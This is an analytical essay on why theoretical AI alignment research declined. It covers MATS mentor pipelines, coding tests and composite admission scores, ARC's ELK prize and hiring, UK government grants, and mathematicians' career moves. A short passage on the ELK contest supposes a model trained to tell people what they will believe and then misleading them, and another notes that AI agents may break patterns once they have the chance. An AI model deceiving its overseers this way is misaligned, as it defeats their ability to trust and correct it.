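Theory also has examples, such as Altair, who was a fellow at both MIRI and MATS before leading Dovetail. But other fellows with a background in theory went elsewhere. Thomas Larsen worked with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter, then continued at MIRI before leaving to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. Hubinger, who had supervised the first MATS fellows in alignment theory, was at Anthropic by late 2024 and mentoring in the evaluations track. Theory thus lost a mentor who went on to train several more in experimental work.

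These are success stories that MATS and its mentors chose to publicize. They show that fellows can become mentors but not how often, and nobody has published separate rates for theorists and experimenters. Many mentors also come from outside the program. For winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 mentors MATS listed were new to the program.

### How a small difference grows

In an invented example, two fields each start with 10 mentors, and every mentor takes two fellows a year. In the first field, 10 percent of fellows become mentors the next year and 5 percent of existing mentors leave. In the second, 5 percent of fellows become mentors and 10 percent of existing mentors leave.

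Suppose a field has M mentors with two fellows each. If a share r of the fellows become mentors and a share d of the mentors leave, the field has M × (1 + 2r − d) mentors the next year. The first field starts with 10 mentors and 20 fellows, gains two mentors and loses half a mentor on average, so it grows by 15 percent a year. The second gains one mentor and loses one, so it stays the same size.

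| After | Mentors in the first field | Mentors in the second field | Second field's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 years | 13.2 | 10 | 43% |
| 4 years | 17.5 | 10 | 36% |
| 6 years | 23.1 | 10 | 30% |

Over the six years, the first field trains about 175 fellows and the second trains 120. In the seventh year, the first has room for 46 new fellows and the second still has room for 20. The second field never shrinks, but its share of mentors falls from half to less than a third. McAleese's headcounts of agent foundations and the wider field follow a similar pattern up to 2023.

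The number of fellows who become mentors matters more here than the number of mentors who leave. If departures in the second field fell to 5 percent, it would have about 13 mentors after six years. If departures stayed at 10 percent but 10 percent of fellows became mentors, it would have almost 18.

The first field would grow more slowly than in the example because most fellows need more than a year before they can supervise anyone. The example also assumes that someone pays for two fellows per mentor, however many mentors there are. MATS had a limited number of places, so a growing group of experimental mentors would have competed with theorists for them unless MATS had reserved some for variety.

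The loop makes an existing difference larger, but we can't tell from the final numbers where the difference came from. Suppose both fields had the same rates throughout, with 10 percent of fellows becoming mentors and 5 percent of mentors leaving, but the second field lost half its mentors at the start because a large employer closed its research team. The second field would grow from 5 mentors to about 12 in six years, while the first would grow to 23. Or suppose the second field kept all 10 mentors and had the same rates, but funders would pay for only one fellow per mentor. It would then end with about 13 mentors.

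Anyone looking only at the sixth year would see that the small field had 10, 12 or 13 mentors, depending on the case, and that it always had fewer mentors and trained fewer newcomers than the large field. They could easily conclude that a lack of mentors had held the small field back from the beginning. The rates themselves would also need explaining. Theory fellows might rarely become mentors because they never learned enough, because nobody offered them a job, or because they stopped believing the work would help.

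## How fellowship applicants were tested and ranked

Newcomers compete for places in mentors' streams. MATS accepted 15 percent of its 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, it offered places to 126 of about 2,200 applicants, or 6 percent. As applications grew, MATS relied more on coding tests and standardized scores to decide which ones mentors should spend time on. These measures could have kept out some strong mathematicians if they gave engineering more weight than the mentors did.

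### The first coding tests

MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal for winter 2023–24 at Ethan Perez's suggestion. Rocket and colleagues explained that streams doing machine-learning experiments needed a better check of programming skill, because assessing it took mentors a lot of effort. The test covered general programming rather than machine learning.

MATS could afford to test only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application first and choose whom to test. Of the fellows they accepted, 40 percent had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15 percent of applicants. If both figures cover only test-takers, perfect scorers were about 2.7 times as likely to get in as the average test-taker. Mentors may have liked many of the perfect scorers for other reasons, and they rejected some of them. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score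 and another with a nearly perfect one, then said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

Mentors also set their own questions. One asked applicants to give their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system (roughly, a random system that changes both gradually and in sudden jumps) and explain their choice. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Someone who knows the subject has to read each of these answers, while a company can give hundreds of people the same coding test and mark it automatically.

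For the next program, MATS bought enough tests to screen all applicants to mentors who required engineering experience. Rocket and colleagues did not mention a similar test of mathematics. They accepted that strict filters would lose some good people, because MATS would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

Most of theory's decline came before these tests, but the tests may have influenced what later applicants chose to learn. MATS advises people who want to improve their technical skills to work on machine-learning and software engineering, attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, and practice coding challenges if their chosen streams use them. This list does not include mathematics. LASR Labs also gave applicants a technical test and then an interview.

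In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that did not lead to an offer. Most of that time, 17 hours, went to the general and stream-specific forms, while the coding test took two hours and a mentor's work test took three. A mathematician who had rarely programmed would have needed much longer to prepare for the coding test.

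### What the coding scores predicted

The most detailed evidence on these tests is MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026. They use anonymized records from five MATS programs and were meant to help design selection for autumn 2026. A technical note in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refers to an instruction file for Claude, so an AI agent probably did some of the work.

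The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees in its summary, but its table shows the share falling from 44 to 35 percent. The tables are more reliable but also have gaps, such as education levels for summer 2026 that add up to only 75 percent.

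MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' coding scores with admission and with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. It measures the link with admission by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. A score unrelated to admission has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

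For the ratings, the analysis uses a rank correlation, which is +1 if the fellows' coding scores and ratings put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Program | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
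| Winter 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The first two rows count people as admitted if they met the mentors' standard, because the data did not include actual offers.

People with better coding scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them more highly afterward. Mentors rated fellows on knowledge of their specialty, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Research execution is probably the closest of these to what a coding test measures, and its correlations with the scores were between −0.09 and −0.04. With about 70 fellows, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, so the negative correlations don't mean that good programmers did worse.

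Programming could still have helped. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and applicants with weaker coding scores usually needed other strengths to get in. Suppose a fellow's rating is the sum of programming skill and research judgment, each marked from 1 to 5. Four people apply. The first has 5 for programming and 3 for judgment, the second 3 and 5, the third 3 and 3, and the fourth 1 and 3. The program takes the first two, who both earn a rating of 8, so programming seems to make no difference among the fellows. If the program had taken everyone, the ratings would have been 8, 8, 6 and 4, and the better programmers would have done better on average.

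Fellows' scores were also probably bunched near the top, as they were in winter 2023–24, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The test may therefore have kept out people who could not have done the work. But the results give little support for choosing the higher scorer of two applicants who can both program well. That choice could deny a mathematician a place in an experimental stream.

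Other information in the applications was not very useful either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores with education, reported skills and, where available, reviewers' marks. Together, these accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three programs, although the paper's summary gives a figure below 25 percent for all three. Each model used data on fewer than 70 fellows, so part of the fit may be due to chance. The ratings are also imperfect, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all four.

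The unsigned analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but MATS kept a version of it. MATS told Empirical applicants for winter 2027 to expect one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, and said the coding assessment took three to five hours.

### A mathematician and an engineer in 2026

Before summer 2026, mentors had done most of the reviewing for their own streams. MATS then moved the early stages to a central process. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. In the Empirical track, these grades produced a single composite score, which largely determined whose applications mentors would see. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

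Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics has a weight of 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 in the final score, and machine-learning engineering has a weight of 0.175, two and a half times as much. The model graded mathematics from the application, whereas applicants could also demonstrate their programming in a test. MATS staff chose the weights by judgment.

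The research grade was then multiplied by 1 if the applicant's research was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

The first of two invented applicants is a mathematician, and all grades run from 0 to 4. Her excellent research in pure mathematics earns a 4, but it counts as distant, which reduces the grade to 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. She gets 1 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. After weighting, her engineering and mathematics grades give her 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9 for technical execution. Her final score is the weighted sum of research, technical execution and soft skills, which is 1.2 + 0.665 + 0.45, or about 2.3.

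The engineer's research on language models is good, so it earns a 3, which is not discounted. He scores 4 in both kinds of engineering, 1 in mathematics and 3 in soft skills. His technical execution score is 2 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.4, and his final score is 1.5 + 1.19 + 0.45 = 3.1.

Empirical applicants who reached the mentors had an average score of 2.46, and most of those who did not had an average of 1.78. The engineer would very probably get through, but the mathematician might not. The multiplier lowers her score by 0.8 points, while her perfect mathematics grade adds only 0.28. If her research had counted as directly relevant, her score would have been almost as high as the engineer's.

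Experience with neural networks is a reasonable criterion for choosing people who will spend 12 weeks experimenting on them. MATS also tried other multipliers, but none raised the AUC for predicting mentors' choices by more than about 0.01. These results don't suggest that mentors valued distant research experience more than its weight in the formula implied.

Applicants could bypass the score in a few ways. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who advanced to mentors because their coding results were in the top 10 percent. At least one stream ranked five of them (36 percent), meaning that it put them on its list of people to take. The rate for all Empirical applicants at that stage was 19 percent, though 14 people are too few for a reliable comparison. Other pathways were for people in one mentor's training program and for applicants whom the language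 model had recommended to particular streams, but none was specifically for outstanding mathematicians.

MATS (2026) had told applicants that January that machine-learning experience was helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics and physics. That may well be true, but the formula made it harder for such people to reach the Empirical mentors. The central score shows how a selection rule can favor engineers, but it was new in 2026, so it could not have affected who entered the field between 2019 and 2025.

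### Which skills mentors chose

MATS could check its formula against the mentors' decisions. After passing the central review, applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. *Are the composite weights right?* fits a statistical model to these rankings to find the weights that best predict whether at least one stream ranked an applicant. The table applies the formula's weights and the fitted weights to the invented mathematician and engineer.

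| Part of the score | MATS's weight | Fitted weight | Mathematician's grade | Engineer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after the multiplier | 0.50 | 0.57 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 | 4 | 1 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total with MATS's weights** | | | **2.3** | **3.1** |
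| **Total with fitted weights** | | | **2.7** | **2.7** |

The fitted weight on mathematics is more than three times the original, and the weight on machine-learning engineering is zero. Under these weights, the two applicants score equally. The formula seems to have undervalued mathematicians even by the standards of mentors who ran experiments.

The evidence for this is weak, however. The model covers 480 applicants, and streams ranked 65 of them. Another 311 Empirical applicants reached the same stage but lacked at least one of the five grades, and streams ranked 82 of those. Applicants left out of the model were therefore about twice as likely to be ranked as those in it. Complete records could have produced quite different weights.

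The fitted formula predicted rankings only slightly better than MATS's own, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.67. The uncertainty ranges, 0.64 to 0.78 and 0.60 to 0.74, overlap heavily. Weighting all five parts equally did about as well as MATS's formula.

The zero for machine-learning engineering is particularly doubtful. It replaced a small negative value from the model. People who are good at machine-learning engineering are often good at software engineering too, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of each skill separately. Most applicants had also reached the mentors through a formula that rewarded machine-learning engineering, so those with little of it usually had other strengths. This can make the skill look less useful than it is.

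Mathematics also mattered much more in some streams than in others. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits separate models to three large groups of streams. In eight interpretability streams, applicants who were one standard deviation better at mathematics, with other grades equal, had about three times the odds of getting onto a list. Mathematics made almost no difference in 11 streams on dangerous capabilities and little difference in 13 streams on control and oversight. The coefficient for the control and oversight streams was +0.15, although the written summary describes it as strongly negative.

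The interpretability streams were experimental, so giving mathematics more weight might have brought more mathematicians into MATS without producing more theorists. The rankings also show only which applicants mentors wanted. MATS did the analysis before the summer 2026 program started, so nobody could compare the grades with fellows' performance.

One large stream, run by researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave its applicants a five-hour engineering exercise. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, among the 87 people who completed it, those with higher mathematics grades tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.17, which could be chance). The composite score was almost uncorrelated with the results (+0.05). Here too, applicants with weaker engineering skills may have needed better mathematics to get that far, which alone could produce a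 negative correlation. Still, the results give no reason to think that high mathematics grades identify good engineers.

Research judgment may have been a better way for a mathematician to stand out. About half of the Empirical applicants who reached mentors took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that test results predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite score did, and were almost unrelated to that score. Streams ranked 47 percent of the people who exceeded expectations on the test and 12 percent of those who fell below them. Coding scores added less, raising the AUC by only 0.01 in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* But in 2026 applicants took the research test after the central review, too late to help a mathematician whom the composite score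 had already ruled out.

### Applicants who chose Theory

The composite formula was designed for Empirical applicants. For the Theory track, MATS looks for mathematical maturity, fluency in formal reasoning and, ideally, written work that mentors can read. Theory applicants for winter 2027 took the same 20-minute reasoning test as everyone else, then applied directly to streams without taking the standardized research and coding assessments.

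MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives numbers by track for summer 2026. Applicants could choose any number of tracks, so the same person may appear in both columns. Each percentage is a share of the number in the row above.

| Stage | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 (87%) | 1,592 (95%) |
| Reached mentor review | 229 (38%) | 638 (40%) |
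| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (33%) | 147 (23%) |
| Offered a place | 36 (48%) | 107 (73%) |

The figure of 638 is lower than the 791 Empirical applicants in the other analyses, which counted anyone who had applied to a stream. Using 791 would reduce the 23 percent to 19 percent.

Applicants who ticked Theory did somewhat worse than Empirical applicants at the first screen and about as well in the rest of the central review. Mentors were then more likely to rank Theory applicants. The big difference was in offers, which went to 73 percent of the ranked applicants who had ticked Empirical and 48 percent of those who had ticked Theory. According to the accompanying summary, Theory applicants did better at most stages, but the table supports this only for the mentors' rankings.

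Everyone whom a stream ranked either got an offer or went on a waitlist. Streams ranked 75 applicants who had ticked Theory and made offers to 36 of them, so the other 39 were waitlisted. These 39 made up 62 percent of the 63 people waitlisted, although only 31 percent of all applicants had ticked Theory.

Many of the people who ticked Theory and received an offer or a waitlist place had also ticked Empirical. Of the 63 people on the waitlist, 39 had ticked Theory and 40 had ticked Empirical, so at least 16 had ticked both. By the same reasoning, at least 17 of the 36 people with offers who had ticked Theory had also ticked Empirical. At most 19 offers and 23 waitlist places therefore went to people who had ticked Theory but not Empirical. The table does not show which stream ranked each person, so some who had ticked Theory may have been waiting for a place in an experimental stream.

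A shortage of places in theory streams would produce this pattern. MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, and mentors could have found more promising theorists than they had room to supervise. If so, some people whom mentors considered good enough for theory did not get a theory place in 2026. The numbers do not show whether the limit was mentors' time or MATS's money, or whether there was a similar shortage in earlier years.

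Some of the difference could also come from how mentors made their lists. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people, and the median stream ranked seven. One theory stream ranked 13 people and another ranked six. A mentor who wants only three fellows but ranks 13 applicants in case some decline can leave ten people on the waitlist.

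## Whether mathematicians came when theoretical work was paid

MATS's summer 2026 waitlist suggests that capable theorists outnumbered the places, but it covers only one fellowship in one season. Several other organizations have paid for theoretical alignment work since 2022. Their offers should have drawn few good applicants if mathematicians were scarce or uninterested, and more than they could take on if money or supervision was scarce.

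### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the most open offer, a contest in January and February 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it holds internally. ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a promising training method.

A contestant might suggest training the model on questions whose answers people can check, hoping it will stay honest on the rest. But the model could learn to give whatever answer a person would believe. It would do perfectly in training, where people know the right answers, and mislead them later whenever their beliefs are wrong. Contestants had to invent a method and then search for flaws like this one, which takes careful reasoning about algorithms but not necessarily programming or advanced mathematics.

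The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January and given eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. The table compares this contest with an earlier one for alignment research in general, using figures from the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

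| Contest | Entries | Awards | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Second round | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third round | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth round | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honorable mentions | $274,000 |

The last round of the older contest had the most money and the fewest entries, so slightly larger prizes were not enough to attract more entrants. The contest's lack of prestige was also a problem. The ELK contest had much more money, a single problem explained in a detailed report, and a larger field of potential entrants. Any of these could explain the response.

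ARC thought 56 of the 197 proposals deserved some money, so it had no trouble finding people who could contribute at this level. The totals do not show how many of these people were mathematicians, and writing a proposal is a much smaller commitment than changing careers. At least one winner, Jacob Hilton, did go further and was on ARC's permanent staff by 2023. He has a PhD in set theory and had worked at OpenAI.

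### A few jobs at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also hiring in early 2022. When it posted *ARC is hiring!*, it had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. It was willing to read a lot of applications and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. Interns would earn $15,000 a month. By its next hiring round, in 2023, Hilton had joined Christiano and Xu, bringing the permanent theory team to three.

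In 2023 the Alignment Research Center had a greater need for people trained in mathematics, physics or computer science, even without alignment experience, because its research had reached concrete mathematical problems. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Around the same time, MATS was introducing its coding test.

ARC wanted to analyze neural networks with a kind of reasoning that number theorists already use. To estimate how often two numbers that differ by 2 are both prime, a number theorist can start by treating their chances of being prime as independent, then correct for known connections, such as the fact that if one is odd, so is the other. Similarly, if two units in a network are each active on half of all inputs, a first guess is that both are active on a quarter of them. A researcher would revise that guess after finding that the network's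 weights link the two units. ARC was trying to make this reasoning formal enough for a computer to check.

Most recruits would start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to stay. If it hosted two visitors at a time for two months each, it would host 12 a year and keep about six. It had only about four full-time staff in 2025. Its hiring pause in January 2024 must explain some of the difference, and some researchers left. ARC may also have found fewer suitable people than it expected, or been unable to supervise more. Its researchers typically checked in with an advisor about twice a week, and in 2023 only three permanent members could advise.

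The people who came had the right backgrounds. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists Hilton as a mentor alongside Victor Lecomte, who did a PhD in theoretical computer science at Stanford, and Mike Winer, a statistical physicist. ARC requires fellows in this stream to be at least potentially interested in joining it full-time by September 2027, so it seems to be recruiting through the fellowship.

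ARC has also helped produce at least one new mentor. George Robinson was a PhD student in algebraic number theory at Oxford and later worked at ARC. According to MATS's *George Robinson*, he now works independently, leads a theory stream in London and wants to build a research effort there on ARC's agenda. His fellows can work on estimating a network's behavior without sampling it, or on the theory of heuristic arguments.

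### Government grants for mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered far more money. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have since raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

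The successful projects come from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading a project on how rules, incentives and information could help control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Researchers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The Stanford team's algorithm follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether this makes training easier to steer.

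UK AISI also published questions in learning theory for applicants to consider. One asks which training algorithms and network designs make a model more likely to become helpful than deceptive. A mathematician could help a great deal to answer it without knowing agent foundations.

Established professors don't need an alignment researcher to supervise them, and they can supervise their own students. Large grants to universities could therefore expand theoretical research even when few alignment theorists are available as mentors. The professors may still need help connecting their work to alignment. UK AISI worked with shortlisted applicants on how their research would make AI safer, as well as on their plans and budgets.

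UK AISI funded about 59 percent of its shortlist, so it evidently found plenty of good proposals. It did not say whether it rejected the other 41 percent for their quality or for lack of money. It also did not break down the 800 applications by field, and many probably proposed experiments. Academics who win a grant can keep their jobs, so the response is better evidence that they will work on alignment while staying at a university than that they will leave one to do it.

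The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, helps to fund the Alignment Project and runs its own Safeguarded AI program on mathematical assurance for AI systems. It also gave a grant to Dovetail, which works on agent foundations and had found more impressive applicants for an earlier fellowship than it could pay. In 2026 Dovetail used the grant to advertise a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics, with a possible extension if money allowed. The grant provided money for more researchers, but limited hiring to people who lived in the UK and were eligible to work there.

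Other offers were for mathematicians who would work closely with experimenters. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* advertised six weeks in London on mathematical approaches to alignment, with mentors who had connected deep mathematics to empirical machine learning. Residents were then supposed to raise philanthropic money for new research groups or other projects, so any lasting work depended on another funder. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, advertised for three research scientists and an engineer in spring 2026. It did not require in-depth knowledge of that theory, which made the jobs more accessible to mathematicians from other specialties.

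### The Theory track in autumn 2026

MATS offered newcomers a wider choice of theoretical subjects. Fellows in the autumn program received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. They also had a computing budget of $8,000 a month, which some theorists would barely need.

MATS wanted Theory fellows who were mathematically mature and independent, wrote clearly about abstract ideas, and could work on problems where finding the right formalization was part of the task. Strong candidates had come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, but their backgrounds mattered less than evidence that they could do difficult formal work. The track's eight streams required very different amounts of mathematics.

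| Subject of the stream | Most relevant skills | Type of research |
|---|---|---|
| When one process should trust another | Proofs, probability, philosophy | Agent foundations |
| How agents model, threaten and merge with one another | Clear and curious thinking | Close to agent foundations |
| ARC's explanations of neural networks | Mathematics, physics or computer science | Theory of neural networks |
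| Simplified models of deep learning | Statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics | Theory of neural networks |
| How networks represent beliefs | Mathematical modeling or engineering | Theory of neural networks |
| How AI systems can prove their outputs correct | Complexity theory | Proof systems |
| How to improve AI reasoning on questions without clear answers | Conceptual argument | Conceptual reasoning |
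| Which AI systems matter morally | Philosophy | AI welfare |

Only Abram Demski's stream, on trust, is explicitly about agent foundations. The stream on interacting agents is close to that topic, since its mentor thinks existing theories of intelligent agency describe groups of agents poorly. Half of the streams apply mathematics to neural networks or to checking AI outputs, and the other two are mainly philosophical. A large number of Theory applicants therefore doesn't mean that many mathematicians applied, and those who did may not want to work on agent foundations.

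The mix of streams changed while MATS was preparing the program. In May, MATS also listed Theory streams on singular learning theory, mathematically grounded defenses against attacks, methods for reverse-engineering networks, and improving human reasoning. The later list omitted these and included several new streams on neural networks, agents and proof systems. Both lists had a single stream labeled as agent foundations in its own description.

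This is a small recovery for agent foundations, which may have had no MATS fellows at all in winter 2024–25. Demski lost his job at MIRI in 2024, and MATS's *Abram Demski* describes him as an independent researcher. MATS gave him fellows to supervise, but agent foundations still had no employer comparable to MIRI. The recovery is much clearer for theory generally, because ARC, Timaeus, UK AISI and MATS have all offered money for mathematics applied to machine learning.

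A recent mathematics graduate is also likely to need less preparation for ARC's work than for Demski's. ARC accepts people with a strong undergraduate background and treats knowledge of machine-learning theory as an optional extra. Demski needs people who can write proofs and are fairly fluent in probability and expected utility theory. He also prefers that they know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present circumstances. Most mathematics students never study that theory.

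### Pressure to leave academic mathematics

Mathematicians have a new reason to consider other careers. In 2026, AI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points and found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of whom worked in pure mathematics. Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release.

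The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The 69.9 percent also includes anyone whose chance of staying fell, whether from 80 to 75 percent or from 80 to 10 percent.

None of the multiple-choice questions asked what people would do instead. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written answers, chosen at random. One respondent said that AI safety was the main career change they were considering, if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could help. Several others considered AI safety more important than the future of mathematics but did not say they planned to work on it. Another wondered whether to study something more applied. These answers show some interest in alignment but not that anyone moved into it.

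A reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised by how many were optimistic. Applications to the autumn MATS program can't settle the question either, because they closed on June 7, before most of the year's results.

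Some established mathematicians have moved into alignment research. Daniel Murfet, who had worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. He had already started working on statistical learning theory, and he left before the results that alarmed early-career mathematicians in 2026.

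The best-known case is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and said after the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* says he is leaving the university, while Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, calls it a leave of absence. Tsimerman had written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and he wants to use formal and verification methods to make AI safer. Cohen also reports that Tsimerman had stopped accepting graduate students who were not engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of mathematics.

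A Fields medalist did not need to leave to find a secure job. His concern about AI explains the move much better than a lack of academic prospects does, and his case is weak evidence of what a worried postdoc would do. Murfet and Tsimerman both went to organizations that study or build machine-learning systems, so neither is an example of a mathematician moving into agent foundations. AI companies can offer mathematicians many other jobs, so a fall in academic employment might mostly benefit teams that make AI more capable.

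### Theory when AI can write proofs

AI's ability to produce mathematical results could also change which theorists are worth hiring. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, point out that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They expect human mathematicians to contribute more through understanding, judgment, vision and communication. Because papers alone are becoming weaker evidence of ability, they want universities to also judge candidates on talks, discussion and collaborative work.

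Alignment theorists already do a lot of work that does not start with a clear mathematical question. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had some purely mathematical problems, which it considered unusually self-contained and suitable for prizes, but much of its other research fell between fully formal problems and informal questions. ARC prefers fellows who can make progress without a formal problem statement. That skill should remain useful for longer than the ability to solve well-defined problems, which AI can take over most easily.

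Demski thinks an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. This suggests that AI tools that make proofs easier to produce would help people with good questions more than people who are only good at proofs. If each skill is scored from 1 to 5, a mathematician with 5 for mathematics and 1 for philosophy has a fit of 5, and so does a philosopher with the reverse. If AI tools let both work as though they had 5 for mathematics, the mathematician's fit stays at 5 while the philosopher's rises to 25. This exaggerates the benefit, because someone who cannot follow a proof may not notice that its definitions assume away the original problem.

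AI could also make theory easier to fit into a short fellowship. The hypothetical theorist in the ten-week timetable spent weeks finding the flaws in two definitions of trust. A model might find them in an afternoon. The theorist would still have to choose another definition, but could try several in the time one takes now. Beginners would then get from theory some of the quick feedback that has made experiments easier for them.

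Using AI for mathematics can hurt people who are still learning. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues worried that there might soon be no entry-level problems left that humans can do and AI can't. Another got their first paper by doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who became their mentor. This respondent wanted professors to keep giving students such projects even when AI could finish them faster. A third said an AI proof could convince them that a result was true without showing them why, because they had not explored the failed approaches themselves.

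In alignment, a correct proof may rest on assumptions that do not describe the actual AI system. MATS quotes Demski's view that a safety technique is "only as good as its safety argument." He thinks observations of intelligent agents are especially hard to generalize, since agents can break a reliable pattern on purpose. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to decide whether those assumptions hold for a system that may behave differently once it has the chance. Fewer people will be able to decide this if beginners stop learning how safety arguments fail.

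Researchers are trying to automate part of this judgment as well. The mentors of the MATS stream on conceptual reasoning expect AI to do most important work soon, including work on alignment. They think companies' usual training makes models better at coding and some kinds of forecasting, but may do little for questions that people can only settle by argument, or even make models worse at them. Their fellows try to improve models on those questions. If they succeed, AI could take over some of the conceptual work that human theorists do now, and paying for more theoretical research would not necessarily mean hiring more people.

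## Did a shortage of mathematically trained mentors cause the decline?

When organizations offered money for theoretical alignment work, promising people usually applied, so a lack of interest among mathematicians does not fully explain theory's decline. Another common explanation is that the field had too few mathematically trained mentors, so newcomers who wanted to do theory learned to run experiments instead. Agent foundations clearly had few mentors, but it is harder to tell whether the shortage came before the decline or resulted from it.

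### Three explanations

Theory may have declined because it lacked mentors, because employers and funders lost interest, or because something else, such as the arrival of capable language models, drew away both newcomers and established theorists. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| | Missing mentors | Falling demand | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes first | Supervision runs short | Jobs and grants run short | Theory looks less promising than experiments |
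| Able applicants | Programs turn them away | They see no career and stop applying | They choose experiments |
| Trained theorists | Employers compete for them | They lack jobs | They switch to experiments or give up |
| Effect of adding only mentors | Theory grows | Trainees leave for lack of jobs | Few people want the places |

These causes can reinforce one another. A theorist who loses a job may stop teaching, which leaves fewer people to train the next mentors. By 2025 any of the three could have produced a small field with few mentors and few jobs, so evidence from the early years is the most useful for telling them apart.

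### Ability, supervision and paid places

A lack of theory mentors is easy to confuse with a lack of money or a lack of people with enough mathematical ability. A program can train only as many theorists as the scarcest of these allows:

New theorists = min(able applicants, people whom mentors can supervise, paid places)

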